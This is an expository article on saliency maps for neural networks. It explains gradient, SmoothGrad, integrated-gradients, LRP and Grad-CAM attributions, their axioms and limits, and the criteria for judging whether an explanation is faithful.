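# What saliency maps can and cannot show about a neural network's internal representations

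## Saliency maps and the four claims drawn from them

A saliency map scores each feature of a neural network's input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, by how much it influenced the network's output. For an image classifier, which takes in a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, the map is usually a second picture laid over the first, bright where the pixels mattered most. For a photograph of a robin on a lawn, the map for the category "robin" might be dark over the grass and bright over the bird's red breast. For a text model, the map is the sentence itself, with each word shaded according to its score. If a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative rates "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful" as positive, "wonderful" would probably have the deepest shading.

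A map belongs to one output at a time. *RISE* (2018), which introduced a way of making maps by hiding random parts of a picture, shows a photograph with one map for "bird" and a separate one for "person". The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* collects half a dozen other names for the technique, "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" among them. (Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for something else, a picture of where people's eyes settle first.)

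Saliency maps are quick to make and easy to look at, and people often infer more from them than a ranking of pixels. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of AI in oncology, warns that clinicians may believe a heatmap gives them insight into mechanism when it gives none. Whether such an inference is sound depends on exactly what the clinician infers, and stating that precisely requires a few facts about how the network computes a score from the pixels.

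### Layers, gradients and representations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The numbers a layer passes on are its activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the same detectors run at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore pictures a layer's activations as a cube whose height and width correspond to positions in the image and whose depth corresponds to the channels, one for each detector.

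The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the robin score by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is about 3. Back-propagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the layers.

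An internal representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network uses in producing its output. Researchers test the two parts of this definition with different tools. To test whether activations carry the information, they often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property from the activations alone. To look for "red breast", a researcher could record a layer's activations on a few thousand bird photographs, half of them showing red breasts, and train the probe to tell the halves apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists logistic regression as a common choice of model. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information.

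Finding out whether the network uses an input feature or an activation requires an intervention, which means setting it to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising dogs.

### Where the maps came from

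Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers, and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique on Bayesian classifiers a few years earlier. They started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but for very small changes to a given image it behaves approximately like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. They used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, and could compute the map for any image and any one of 1,000 categories with a single backward pass.

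*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used saliency maps for a modest purpose, to identify which pixels in an image support a given class. It also used them to locate objects. In a 2013 competition, its system had an error rate of 46.4 per cent after training only on category labels, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was also trained on object positions. The paper cautions that a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so the system used colour matching to extend the highlighted region to the rest of it. At about the same time, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a more direct method, covering parts of an image and observing how the classifier's output changed.

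According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), gradient-based saliency dominated the interpretation of vision networks by 2020. Researchers who worked on text sometimes borrowed it but relied more on probes and other tools. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at that time. He has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal mechanisms from saliency methods, which were drawing growing scepticism.

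Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* argues for looking inside a network by comparing it to a computer program. The space of possible images is far too large to explore, so a saliency map covers only the neighbourhood of one image. An engineer who takes apart an unfamiliar program can instead read the code, which is finite however many inputs the program accepts. In a network, the weights correspond to the code and the activations to the variables. An instruction such as "y = x + 5" means nothing until one knows what x and y stand for, so the work begins with finding out what the activations stand for. Olah expected it to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program. Barez and colleagues still take much the same view of saliency maps, which they say help with triage and debugging but are not enough to explain the internal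 computation.

### Four claims about a robin

In the earlier example of the robin on the lawn, the classifier gives "robin" a high score, and the map highlights the red breast. A person could draw any of four conclusions from this map.

1. *Sensitivity*: the robin score changes if these pixels change slightly in this image.
2. *Reliance*: the network uses the red breast to recognise robins across images.
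3. *Content*: some component inside the network represents "red breast".
4. *Structure*: the network combines that component with others in a certain way to reach its decision.

The claims become more ambitious, but the later ones don't always imply the earlier ones. For example, a network can rely on the red breast yet show little sensitivity to it in a particular photograph, if the score is so close to its maximum that making the breast slightly paler barely changes the score.

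A plain gradient map measures sensitivity directly, so the map is itself the evidence for this claim, and anyone can check it by altering a few pixels and running the network again. Many later methods alter or replace the gradient, and whether their maps support even this claim depends on their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network does. The claim holds only where the linear approximation behind it is accurate, a limit that Räuker and colleagues stress for gradient-based explanations generally. It may also stop holding after a small change to the input. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review of heart-rhythm diagnosis in children, points out that background noise or a slight movement of an electrode can shift the bright region of a heatmap a long way while the diagnosis stays the same.

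An explanation of a saliency map can move from sensitivity to a stronger claim within a sentence. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction, and then adds that the network is "looking at" it. The first description is correct, but the second encourages readers to think that the network has found the breast and relies on it.

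Establishing reliance takes more than a single photograph. One could recolour the breast grey in several hundred pictures of robins, recolour an equally large patch of background in the same pictures as a control, and compare how far the robin score falls. Painting red breasts on sparrows would also help. *Contrastive learning of extragalactic stellar streams* (2026) describes a case that needed a test of this sort. The question was whether the network attended to tidal features, the faint trails of stars that gravity draws out of galaxies. The paper concluded that the map of a single image could not settle this, because many other features lit up as well.

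A network's design can also make the inputs it is sensitive to differ from those it relies on. *ConwayNet* (2026) studies classifiers of handwritten digits with lateral inhibition, in which active units damp their neighbours. In a simple fully connected network, the maps emphasised the digit because of the sensitivity that lateral inhibition builds in, and they did not reflect what the network relied on. In the convolutional version, the maps could be read as showing what the network relied on, but the main causal evidence came from a separate test without gradients on 1,000 test images, with the maps as supporting evidence.

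The same question arises in medical imaging, where more is at stake. Heatmaps for cancer classifiers can highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. Such a heatmap may reveal a real flaw in the network, which has learned to rely on staples because they appeared alongside the disease in its training data. Or the network may hardly depend on the staples, and the highlight is a quirk of the map. The heatmap alone cannot show which explanation is right, but editing the staples out of many scans and running the network again would.

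Even if the recolouring experiment shows that the network relies on that region of the bird, "red breast" is still a human description of it. The network might respond to any red patch, or to a rounded shape below a dark head, whatever its colour. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, met this problem with a bird classifier and a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlighted the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but did not show whether their colour, their shape or both had mattered. Maps for other species also almost always highlighted the head or upper body.

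In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" maps look essentially the same. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct class, because readers then can't see that a wrong class produces a similar map. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a saliency map keeps the positions in the cube of activations but sums over its depth, so it doesn't show which detectors were active at each position. This helps explain why the maps for two unrelated classes can look alike.

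Claims about content therefore need evidence from inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues traced the flicker's score back through one channel at a time and collected the image patches for which each channel mattered most. For one channel the patches were all red, and for another they were black or brown eyes. The red channel also contributed at the bird's tail, which has a red streak, so "red spot, anywhere" would be a better label for it than "red head stripe". The researchers acknowledge that the labels came from their own interpretation of the patches.

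*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter standard, with seven arguments that certain neurons in a vision network detect curves. Images optimised to excite such a neuron show curves, and the photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves also activate it, but straight lines and sharp corners do not. Rotating the picture gradually lowers the neuron's activation and raises that of the detector for the next angle. The other three arguments concern the network's connections. The incoming weights amount to a recognisable procedure for finding curves, and later neurons that detect circles and other curved shapes use the neuron's output. Finally, weights that the researchers set by hand, based on this understanding, largely reproduce the original behaviour.

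One neuron can respond to several different things. The network that Olah and colleagues studied has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Similarly, a neuron that fires on every robin in a test set might also fire on fire engines. A concept can also be spread across several neurons. Olah and colleagues found that the network forms a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads it in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

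Probes can help find a component if they are used with care. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods lacked proper experimental design and appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. Even a sound probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) makes this objection to the study of activations in general, since patterns among them do not reveal how internal elements affect the output. Testing for this in the robin example requires intervening on the candidate component. If the network uses it to detect red breasts, silencing it should lower the robin score on pictures with red breasts and leave the score about the same on the others.

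A claim about structure goes further and describes how the components work together. For example, a network might give a photograph a robin score of 5, with a "red breast" component and a "thin beak" component both active. If the network adds up evidence, silencing the breast component might lower the score to 2, silencing the beak component to 3, and silencing both to 0. If the network requires both features together, silencing either one lowers the score to 0. The two networks could produce very similar maps for the photograph, so telling them apart requires intervening on the components both separately and together.

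Olah and colleagues describe arrangements of this kind, which they read from a network's weights. A car detector responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The network detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other before a later layer merges them. A network could also detect dog heads from eyes, fur and snout in any order, and a heatmap that is bright over the dog's face would fit either method. Similarly, a map may highlight the part of a heart trace that a cardiologist would examine, but *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* states that this does not prove the algorithm reasons as a cardiologist would.

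A structural claim can be tested because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. A correct prediction supports the account of that circuit but doesn't show that the account is complete. Barez and colleagues caution that an analysis may find a pathway that contributes to the decision and miss others that also contribute.

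## Computing the scores and reading what they measure

A plain gradient map measures sensitivity, the first of the four claims about the robin, but many saliency maps measure something else. All the methods start from the same function f, which maps an input x with features x₁, x₂, … to the network's score for one class. They differ in where they evaluate the gradient, and some also alter it as it passes back through the layers, so the result is no longer a gradient.

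### One gradient at one input

The plain gradient method gives feature i the score

∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

The gradient for an input feature measures how fast the class score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. A colour pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and so has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three. Dropping the signs hides whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score, but for photographs it often gives a clearer map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that this is because the sign depends on the surroundings. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients for "ball", while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the highest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise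 leave the rest of the map almost black.

Gradient times input gives feature i the score

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Gradient times input gives what a feature would contribute if the network were a linear function with the gradients as its weights. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from the gradient alone with an investor who puts x₁ and x₂ dollars into two investments and will have 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both results are correct, but they rank the investments in opposite orders.

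Multiplying the gradients by the input image can hide parts of the image from the map and add edges to it. If the network encodes black as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues add that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradients have none.

Both methods also fail where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the standard example, a network with one input:

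f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output is 1 higher than it would be at x = 0. This is saturation, and a robin score that is already close to its maximum is another case of it.

### Averages over many inputs

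SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the n gradients:

(1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated each time at x + noise.

SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best maps, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that if the signs are kept, the average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of f. Taking absolute values before averaging breaks this relation. The blurring is too local to fix saturation, at least in the example above. With x = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than one copy in a million falls below 1, where the function has a slope, so the score stays practically 0.

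Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages over a longer range. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and it follows the straight line from there to x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′).

A feature's integrated gradients score is its share of the change in the network's output as all the features move together from baseline to input. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

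In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually gave a result within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Anyone can check the result by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the difference between the two outputs.

The score depends on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 0.5 gives x = 2 a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives it a score of 0, because the output is the same at 1 and 2. With several features, the baseline also changes how they rank. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores ½. From (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct, so a map is incomplete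 unless its baseline is stated.

For photographs the usual baseline is a black image. A black pixel does not differ from this baseline, so it scores 0 whatever its role, which is again the problem of the black ball. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero class score and also conveys no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because a slightly doctored photograph of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", and if it were used as the baseline, traces of the doctoring would appear in the elephant's map. An image of pure noise would meet both conditions as well as a black one does, so the advice rules out some baselines but does not single one out. Some later variants average over many baselines from the training data.

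### Integrated gradients as a series of small interventions

The sum that approximates integrated gradients has a causal interpretation. It uses m points on the line from baseline to input. If we change only feature i at one of these points, by one m-th of its total distance, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m, the class score changes by approximately the gradient at that point times the size of the step. Adding up these changes over all m points gives the integrated-gradients score. The score is therefore the total distance multiplied by the average effect, per unit of change, of small interventions on that feature along the line.

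Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arise. This matters for claims about the world, such as how a diagnosis would change if a patient's blood pressure fell, because other measurements would probably change too. It matters less for claims about the network's own function, which researchers can test by changing the pixels.

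Even so, this reading of the scores is limited in two ways. First, most of the interventions are made on images other than the one in question. With a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the photograph, and the darkest may be unlike anything in the training data. Second, the interventions are small, and their average effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the line from baseline to input, x₂ is always three times x₁, so a small change to x₂ never affects the output. The method therefore gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, yet setting x₂ to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. A rival method from economics, which switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, gives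 each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

### Methods that change the backward pass

Unlike the four methods so far, Guided Backpropagation does not use the true gradient. In ordinary back-propagation, a ReLU unit lets the gradient through if it was active on the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. Guided Backpropagation also requires the signal arriving from the layer above to be positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method to show which parts of an image excite a neuron in a high layer, and described its result as an "imputed version" of the gradient. Because every ReLU discards the negative signals that reach it, the result does not in general measure the effect of any change to the image.

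A small network shows what gets lost:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1 and the true gradient for x₂ is −1, so raising x₂ lowers the output. Guided Backpropagation gives 0 for x₂ because the signal reaching that unit is negative. Evidence against a class can disappear from the map this way. The maps are sharp, but they look much the same when random weights replace the trained ones.

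Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward too, but it divides up the class score itself. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit j then hands its relevance Rⱼ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ).

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias of unit j, a constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum. A version called the ε-rule also adds a small number ε, with the same sign as the denominator, to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. A feature's LRP score is the part of the class score that reaches it when every unit splits its relevance in this proportion.

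Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule amounts to gradient times input with one substitution. The ε-rule uses the ratio of a nonlinear function's output to its input where back-propagation uses the function's slope. For a ReLU the two are equal, both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so in a ReLU network the ε-rule gives the same map as gradient times input, including the 0 in the saturation example. A sigmoid's output at zero is not zero, so the ratio can become enormous for small inputs, concentrating the relevance on a few features. LRP has other rules, some of which favour positive contributions, and users often mix them from layer to layer, so "LRP" alone does not specify which quantity was computed.

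DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. It replaces the slope of the unit's nonlinearity with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was often a good, fast approximation to integrated gradients, but not in networks that multiply activations together.

Grad-CAM keeps the true gradient but stops before it reaches the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel of the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions, which gives channel k a weight αₖ. The map is then

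ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the channel's activation at each position. It reports how strongly the channels active in each region favour the class, judging every channel by its average gradient over the whole image. The software enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the photograph, so the smooth blobs on a Grad-CAM map come from interpolation and have no pixel-level meaning. The averaging can also mislead. If a channel raises the score in one place and lowers it equally in another, its weight is 0 and it drops out of the map in both.

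### Completeness, linearity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed judging methods by axioms because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. It satisfies linearity if the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of the two networks' scores. It satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function.

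| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes, with signs kept | Yes |
| Gradient times input | In linear models and in ReLU networks without biases | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes, with signs kept | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | Only before the final ReLU | No, it depends on one internal layer |
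| LRP, ε-rule | In networks without biases whose nonlinear functions are 0 at 0 | Yes | In ReLU networks |

The last entry needs defending because Sundararajan and colleagues state that LRP violates implementation invariance. Their evidence is the small network above and a second one, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which computes the same function. At (3, 1), integrated gradients scores the two features 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first but 2 and −1 in the second, and LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT if the biases receive no relevance. The ε-rule in the form that Ancona and colleagues analyse gives the biases their share and returns 3 and −1 for both networks. These scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, because the biases hold the remaining −1. The disagreement is therefore about which version of LRP is meant.

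Integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms, but so does the same calculation along any other path from the baseline to the input, as long as the path doesn't depend on the network. The scores add up to the same total on every such path, but each feature's share can change. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on the grounds that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values should receive equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a stated class of methods. A user who accepts one of these sets still has to choose the baseline.

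### A limit on what any map can satisfy

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that no saliency map can in general satisfy both completeness and a requirement they call weak dependence. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Weak dependence requires the map to be the same for every input in a region, since the network's sensitivities are the same throughout it. Plain gradients meet this requirement. Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more broadly than above, requiring only that some fixed formula recover the output (or the difference in outputs, if there is a baseline) from the map and the input. Adding up the scores is one such formula.

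The conflict arises because a linear function of D features has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a map has room for only D. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). All three points lie in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet x₂ gets the higher score at (1.5, 1.5). This happens because the scores depend on the gradients along the whole line from the baseline, part of which runs through the first region. A reader who treats an integrated-gradients map as a measure of sensitivity can therefore get the order of the features wrong.

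Their remedy is to give the biases scores as well. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The full-gradient consists of the input gradients and the bias terms, and satisfies both requirements without a baseline. In the saturation example, both 1s in the formula are biases. At x = 2, the input receives a score of 0, the first bias 1 and the second 0. At x = 0.5, the input receives 0.5, the first bias 1 and the second −1, and these three scores add up to the output of 0.5.

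This is exact, but at x = 2 it attributes the whole output to a constant, which does little to show which feature mattered. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret arrange the bias terms by position and add them to the input's map to make a picture called FullGrad. Because they take absolute values and rescale each layer in the process, the picture no longer adds up to the output, and the proof applies only to the full list of numbers.

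### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps of photographs usually contain many bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the network's decision may really depend on these pixels, but they favour another explanation, that the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. As evidence, they gradually added noise to an image, always too little for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel varied widely. If their explanation is right, the gradient should be more meaningful when averaged over many slightly noisy copies of the image, which is what SmoothGrad does. SmoothGrad's maps are tidier, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, and Smilkov and colleagues say that the improvement may have other causes. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), SmoothGrad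 also introduces noise into the map because some of the copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, and this noise can make up 12.6 per cent of a map.

Saturation is sometimes given as a third explanation. It accounts well for important pixels that appear dark in the map, but less well for unimportant ones that appear bright.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, object that researchers had built many methods on these hypotheses without testing them. They propose that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass, so gradients flow back to those features too. To test whether a map can highlight something useless, they replaced the top left corner of every training image in a small photograph collection with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The trained network was about as accurate as before, and its gradient maps were nonzero on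 the patch. In a second experiment, on 100 images, they switched off activations at background positions and at object positions. Losing the object activations hurt classification much more, but the network appeared to pass both kinds forward about equally often. Kim and colleagues judged this by looking at the activations and left measuring it to future work.

They conclude from the random patch that saliency maps can be untruthful. That is right if a map is supposed to show which pixels are useful for the task. But the map correctly shows the network's sensitivity, because changing the patch in the corner of the picture does change the score a little, even though the patch is useless for the task. Two other observations also place at least part of the noise in the network. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images sharpens the maps, and Kim and colleagues cite work in which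 networks trained to resist adversarial images have much cleaner maps. The explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much of the noise each one accounts for. A method that removes the noise may therefore also remove accurate information about the network's sensitivity.

### Use on transformers

Most of these methods date from the years of convolutional networks. Current language models are transformers, whose attention layers compute, for each word, a weighted mixture of information from other words. Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search ended in April 2025, name two attribution methods as standard for transformers. One is LRP with added rules for carrying relevance back through the attention layers. The other is attention rollout, which uses no gradients and multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Attention weights are doubtful evidence on their own, because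 very different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

Plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need only a differentiable network, so their formulas carry over unchanged. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the convolutional layer. For text, the features are the numbers in each word's embedding, the list that represents the word at the network's input. The usual baseline for integrated gradients sets all these numbers to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but they acknowledge that the all-zero embedding is not a valid input.

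## Choosing the criteria for judging an explanation

Two people can agree on every number in a saliency map and still disagree about whether it explains the robin score. One may want to know whether the map describes the network accurately, and the other whether a birdwatcher would find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call these criteria faithfulness and plausibility, respectively, and complain that many papers confuse them.

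### Faithfulness and plausibility

A convincing explanation that misdescribes the network may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the program reached that prediction.

They also imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. These maps would help people make better decisions, because people would trust the answers whose maps looked sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier decides. Measuring only how well people perform with an explanation therefore can't establish that the explanation is faithful.

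Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, since anyone who could judge it would already understand the network and wouldn't need the map. Human annotations cause a similar problem. If testers compare a map with a hand-drawn outline of a robin on a lawn, a map that covers the bird scores perfectly even if the network relied on the lawn. Networks designed to be interpretable, which Rudin recommends, need the same tests as any others.

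### Degrees of faithfulness

An explanation simple enough for people to follow leaves out part of what the network does, and for some inputs the missing part will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that anyone looking for a counterexample to a method will almost always find one, so a counterexample is weak evidence against the method. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular network and task, or for a particular region of the input space. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

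An explanation must make a definite claim before its degree of faithfulness can be measured. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the network for the altered inputs. The training condition would exclude many common choices of altered input, such as the darkened photographs that integrated gradients uses with a black baseline.

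*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a claim as directly verifiable only if running the network on a specific input can settle it. "The robin score falls below 3 if the breast is grey" can be tested this way, but "the breast has an importance of 0.8" cannot. The paper therefore classes gradients and saliency maps as useful but potentially unfaithful evidence. Someone with a plain gradient map can move closer to the standard by using the scores to predict the effects of particular edits, then running the network on the edited images.

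People who agree to measure faithfulness by the network's outputs can still disagree about which explanation is more faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight published measures in a common form and proved that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a network adds 4 to the robin score if it detects a red breast, a thin beak or both, and adds 1 if it detects a brown tail. A photograph with all three features scores 5. One explanation highlights the breast and another highlights the tail.

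- If we keep only the named feature, the breast gives a score of 4 and the tail gives 1, so the breast is the better explanation.
- If we remove only the named feature, the score stays at 5 without the breast and falls to 4 without the tail, so the tail is the better explanation.

Both calculations are correct, but one tests whether a feature is enough to support the decision, and the other tests whether the decision depends on that feature. A highlighted region on a map could mean either. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim it makes.

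Their main case is the notice in which an American lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the averaging method from economics that gave each feature ½ in the min(x₁, x₂) example. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

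Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing just one has no effect, so this method would treat both factors as irrelevant. The purpose of the notice is a reason not to divide joint effects among the factors in this case, but it doesn't determine which rule lenders should use instead.

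All eight measures compare only the network's outputs on different inputs, so a perfect result on any of them would not settle the claims about content and structure. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Implementation invariance reflects the same idea. This assumption is reasonable for a claim about sensitivity, which depends only on the function, but not for a claim about structure, because two networks can compute the same function by different internal steps.

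### Explanations as answers to "what if?"

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. To do this it needs a generalization that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect, and the generalization must be correct for the actual case and for at least one case with a different outcome. Buijsman (2022) applied this account to AI. Let b be the network and X₁ the input. A generalization G explains the output b(X₁) if

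G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± δ, and G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± δ for some X₂ with b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁),

where δ is the error we are willing to accept.

Buijsman argues that an explanation should include a generalization, using the example of a baseball that breaks a window. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain the event, but only because it suggests the rule that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed. "If the Earth had been much heavier, the window would not have broken" is also true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it explains very little to anyone who doesn't supply the law of gravity. Similarly, one image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. We can't tell from this alone when else the classifier will make that mistake.

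A rule that covers only one outcome doesn't explain much. Fong and Vedaldi, who developed a saliency method, defined an explanation as a rule that predicts a classifier's response, such as "it responds to exactly the robin images". Buijsman compares this to giving a long list of robin sightings to a child who asks why a bird is a robin. "Because it has a distinctive red breast" is a better answer, since it implies that a bird without one would be called something else.

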